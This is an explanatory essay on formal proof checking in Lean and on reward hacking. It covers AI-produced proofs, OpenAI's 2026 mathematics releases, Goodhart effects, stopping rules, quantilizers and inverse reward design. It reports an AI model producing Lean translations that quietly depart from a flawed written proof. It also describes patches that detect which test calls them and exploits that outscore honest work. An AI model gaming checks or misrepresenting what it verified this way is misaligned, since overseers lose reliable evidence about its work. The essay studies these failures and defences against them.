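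Even a perfect kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n+y^n=z^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so a formal version that left out "positive" would be false, since $0^3+1^3=1^3$. A system could refute it in one line, and Lean would accept the refutation.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, faces this difficulty with a set of 68 mathematical problems that it scores with Lean. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already formalised 50 of them, and Epoch AI used an AI system to formalise the other 18. Those 18 formalisations passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warns that errors may remain.

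A stronger prover can make such errors matter less or more. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 sound statements and 20 faulty ones that are trivial to prove. A weak prover that solves 10 of the sound statements and all the faulty ones has 30 passes, two-thirds of them worthless. A stronger one that solves 200 sound statements and all the faulty ones has 220 passes, of which 9 per cent are worthless, so a pass becomes better evidence as the prover improves. But if the faults are subtle, the weak prover may miss all 20 faulty statements while the strong one proves them all, and the worthless share rises from 0 to 9 per cent.

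### Lean proofs that differ from the written ones

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two do not match. One lemma in the paper controls the first $m$ derivatives of a solution using $m+4$ derivatives of the input. The closest Lean result needs $m+5$, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on a term involving pressure, using a different argument.

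Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, a reader can rely on the check to know whether the theorem is true, but not whether the paper's argument works. Whether passing the check indicates the intended quality therefore depends on which of these the reader has in mind.

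Lean can accept a translation that is not faithful to the original proof. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a correct theorem, that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, with a wrong proof. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 at $x=0$, where the expression itself is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. They explain that if a model revises its translation until Lean accepts it, nothing in the procedure rewards faithfulness to the original. When the original is wrong, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

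A better model can make Lean's acceptance of a translation weaker evidence that the written proof is correct. Suppose that 80 of 100 written proofs are correct. A weak model formalises 40 of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones, so every accepted translation comes from a correct proof. A strong model formalises all 80 correct proofs, and also repairs and formalises 15 of the wrong ones. Only 84 per cent of its accepted translations come from correct proofs, although every theorem that Lean accepted is still true. These numbers are invented, but the effect comes from the procedure that Bastounis and colleagues describe.

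They also argue that translating mathematical language faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That argument concerns a method that would work for every text. A mathematician can still compare one short statement with its formal version, and judging whether a theorem is true requires comparing only the statement and the definitions it uses.

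### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which a model had formalised the argument for each result in Lean. Its release of 6 October was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, but less thoroughly checked. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

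Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the proofs without a Lean check. A convincing manuscript is only evidence that such a proof is correct, and the sign error is a small example of how that evidence can mislead. A faithful formalisation would have exposed the error, but one that departed from the manuscript might have corrected it in the code and left it in the text.

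Readers can also easily mistake which result a Lean proof covers. One manuscript on the Calderón problem, which asks whether electrical measurements on the surface of a body determine its interior, claims that under certain conditions they do, up to a change of coordinates. Cârstea and Oksanen (2026), in *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem*, point out that OpenAI's Lean proof in the same group of results covers a case in which the measurements do *not* determine the interior. A reader who saw only that the group had a Lean proof could easily think Lean had confirmed the main theorem.

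Cârstea and Oksanen then produced a Lean proof of a special case, in which the body is a three-dimensional ball and the measurements cover its whole surface. They fixed the formal statement on 8 October, before AI tools began looking for a proof, and kept it unchanged in the repository so that anyone can run comparator on it. A prover therefore could not weaken the statement to make it provable. This is a useful precaution for any objective under optimisation pressure, though it works only if the original statement is right.

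A proof's correctness doesn't show that it was worth having. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory and found only seven notable and only one formally verified. Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems, and OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If a system can choose which statements to prove, a reward for accepted proofs favours easy theorems. Lean gives the reward a stable meaning only as a test of whether a statement follows, so someone else has to decide which statements matter.

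### Stopping before the true reward falls

Most goals have no such procedure, so the next option is to limit optimisation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why optimising an imperfect reward often helps at first and then does harm. As in the argument about hackable rewards, a policy is a point in a space of action frequencies, and a reward is an arrow. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the direction of the imperfect reward's arrow until it reaches a face. If that arrow is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's arrow and training starts inside the solid, this first stretch always raises the true reward. The policy then slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the imperfect reward, which may lower the true reward.

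"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tested how often optimising an imperfect reward first raises the true reward and then lowers it. The experiments used small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, and each imperfect reward was a mix of the true reward and a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. This figure depends on how the environments and rewards were sampled, so it isn't an estimate for language models, but it shows that the effect is common and not inevitable.

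The geometry also provides a rule for when to stop. If the true reward's arrow is at most an angle $\theta$ from the training reward's arrow $R_1$, training should stop as soon as the next step would satisfy

$$\frac{\text{gain in score}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin(\theta)\,|R_1|.$$

In a two-dimensional example, $R_1$ has length 1 and points 30 degrees above the horizontal. When the policy reaches a vertical wall, it can only slide up, and each unit of movement raises the score by $\cos 60°=0.5$. If $\theta$ is 20 degrees, $\sin\theta$ is 0.34, which is less than 0.5, so training can safely continue. If $\theta$ is 40 degrees, $\sin\theta$ is 0.64, which is more than 0.5, so training should stop at the wall. The true reward might then point 10 degrees below the horizontal, in which case each further unit of movement would lower it by 0.17.

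But the true arrow might point 70 degrees above the horizontal, and then stopping gives up 0.94 per unit. The rule is cautious because it protects against the worst reward within the angle. In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time, but the policies lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the two rewards were close.

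Karwowski and colleagues constructed both rewards, so they could compute the angle. Developers have to estimate it, perhaps by asking experts to judge some behaviour. This estimate is likely to fail first under stronger optimisation, because the experts can judge only behaviour they have been shown, and a stronger optimiser reaches behaviour that nobody has seen. If the true angle is larger than the assumed one, the rule may give no protection.

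Maier and colleagues conclude that, because the harmful point is hard to locate, developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. The stopping rule is one such limit, and it can work without locating the harmful point because it only has to stop optimisation before that point for every true reward within the angle. Whether this answers their worry depends on whether anyone can justify the angle for a large model.

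### Correlated proxies

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (ICLR 2025) start from a quantity that is easier to estimate, the correlation $r$ between the training reward and the true reward in the behaviour of a reference policy that developers already consider acceptable. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising a correlated reward produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference. This is narrower than hackability, which requires only that the two rewards rank some pair of policies differently.

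Their guarantee follows from a short calculation. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and call the true one $X$ and the training one $Y$. Then $Y=rX+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is the part of $Y$ unrelated to $X$. Let $\chi^2$ be the average squared amount by which the new policy changes the relative frequency of each kind of behaviour. A new policy can raise the average of $Z$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

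$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]\ \ge\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

The new policy is certain to beat the reference if its gain in score, divided by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This is the same stopping rule with a different measure of distance, because the correlation $r$ is the cosine of an angle and $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is the sine of that angle.

To see how the requirement grows with pressure, suppose scores under the reference policy are normally distributed and a selector keeps only the highest-scoring fraction.

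| Share kept | Gain in score | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 3.00 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 9.95 | 0.96 |

With a correlation of 0.7, keeping the top half is certain to help, but keeping the top 1 per cent might do harm. Developers who want a guaranteed improvement must therefore keep the top half, even though keeping only the top 1 per cent would often have been better.

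Developers who train language models commonly penalise changes in the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise the $\chi^2$ divergence over both the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes there. They report that this reduced reward hacking more effectively than the common penalty in four realistic settings, including training a language model from human feedback.

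The calculation again depends on an estimate, which is its weak point. If the reference policy produces an exploit once in a thousand attempts, a sample of 500 outputs will contain none about 61 per cent of the time. The measured correlation will then be too high if those exploits combine high scores with very poor work. Strong optimisation can make such exploits common, even though moderate optimisation may never do so. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong Goodhart's law depends on errors with a power-law tail, and the calculation does not cover these when their density falls as $x^{-3}$, because it requires finite standard deviations.

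### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a limit in 2016 that needs no correlation at all. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, for example those that people would take. It ranks the actions by score and chooses at random from the top share $q$, in proportion to their base probabilities, instead of taking the best one. No action can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

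$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 per cent of actions causes at most 100 times the expected harm of people's ordinary choices. If people would cause a disaster once in a million choices, the quantilizer would cause it at most once in 10,000, even if the score strongly favours the disaster and nobody has foreseen it. A maximiser has no such bound, since it might choose the disastrous action every time.

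The bound gives little protection if bad actions are common to begin with. Suppose 1 per cent of a policy's programs are exploits and they score higher than honest programs. Then the top 1 per cent consists entirely of exploits. Choosing from the top 10 per cent would limit exploits to a tenth of the output, but it would also weaken the search. If quality is normally distributed and the score measures it perfectly, the top 10 per cent averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the top 1 per cent averages 2.67, while the best of a million attempts would be about 4.9 above it.

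Stronger optimisation first breaks the assumption that the base distribution stays fixed and selection happens only once. If developers train a policy to imitate the top 1 per cent of its outputs and then select from the new policy in the same way, an action can become 10,000 times as likely as it was originally. After three rounds the factor can reach a million, so a disaster that had a one-in-a-million chance could become the usual result. Long tasks have the same problem, because a harm that takes two unusual steps can become 10,000 times as likely if the quantilizer chooses each step separately. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but good plans are much rarer in the base distribution than good single steps.

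### Rewards as evidence

A different approach leaves the optimiser strong and changes how it interprets the reward. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which a robot treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the true one. The robot assumes that the designer had a particular setting in mind and probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour there. If $\tilde R$ is the written reward and $R^*$ the true one,

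$$P(\tilde R\mid R^*)\propto e^{\beta V(\tilde R,R^*)},$$

where $V$ is how good, by $R^*$, the behaviour produced by $\tilde R$ would be in the design setting, and $\beta$ is how reliably the designer chooses well. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

In their main illustration, a designer writes a reward for terrain without lava, and the robot is later used where there is lava. Suppose the written reward deducts 1 for each square of path and, because nobody thought of lava, nothing for lava. A robot that follows this reward literally would cross two squares of lava to avoid a detour of four squares of path. But the design setting had no lava, so lava's value made no difference to behaviour there, and the written reward is no evidence of what that value should be. If the robot instead assigns equal probability to a deduction of 0 or 10 for each square of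 lava, the expected deduction for crossing is 10, so it takes the detour, which deducts 4. If the lava turns out to be harmless, the detour was unnecessary, and a robot that assumes the worst about everything unfamiliar may get little done.

Inverse reward design resembles Lange's account of generalisations that are reliable for a field's purposes, because a designer can rely on a reward without claiming that it ranks every possible policy correctly. But anatomists can ignore cases that don't concern their field, whereas a robot may have to act in cases its designer never considered. Under inverse reward design, the robot treats the reward as giving no information about those cases, rather than as an instruction to be indifferent.

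This would be a sensible reading of many software tests. Programmers wrote the tests in SWE-bench's projects to check fixes by people who were trying to fix the bug, and a pass is good evidence that such a fix works. It was never evidence about a patch that inspects which test is calling it, so we don't have to say that the test's meaning has changed when such a patch passes.

Inverse reward design still depends on recognising when a case is new, which stronger optimisation makes harder. The formula assumes that the designer knew roughly what behaviour the reward would produce in the design setting. If the designer had only watched a weak optimiser, a stronger one may find an exploit on the same terrain, with no lava to show that anything has changed. The robot would then treat the reward as good evidence for behaviour the designer had never considered.
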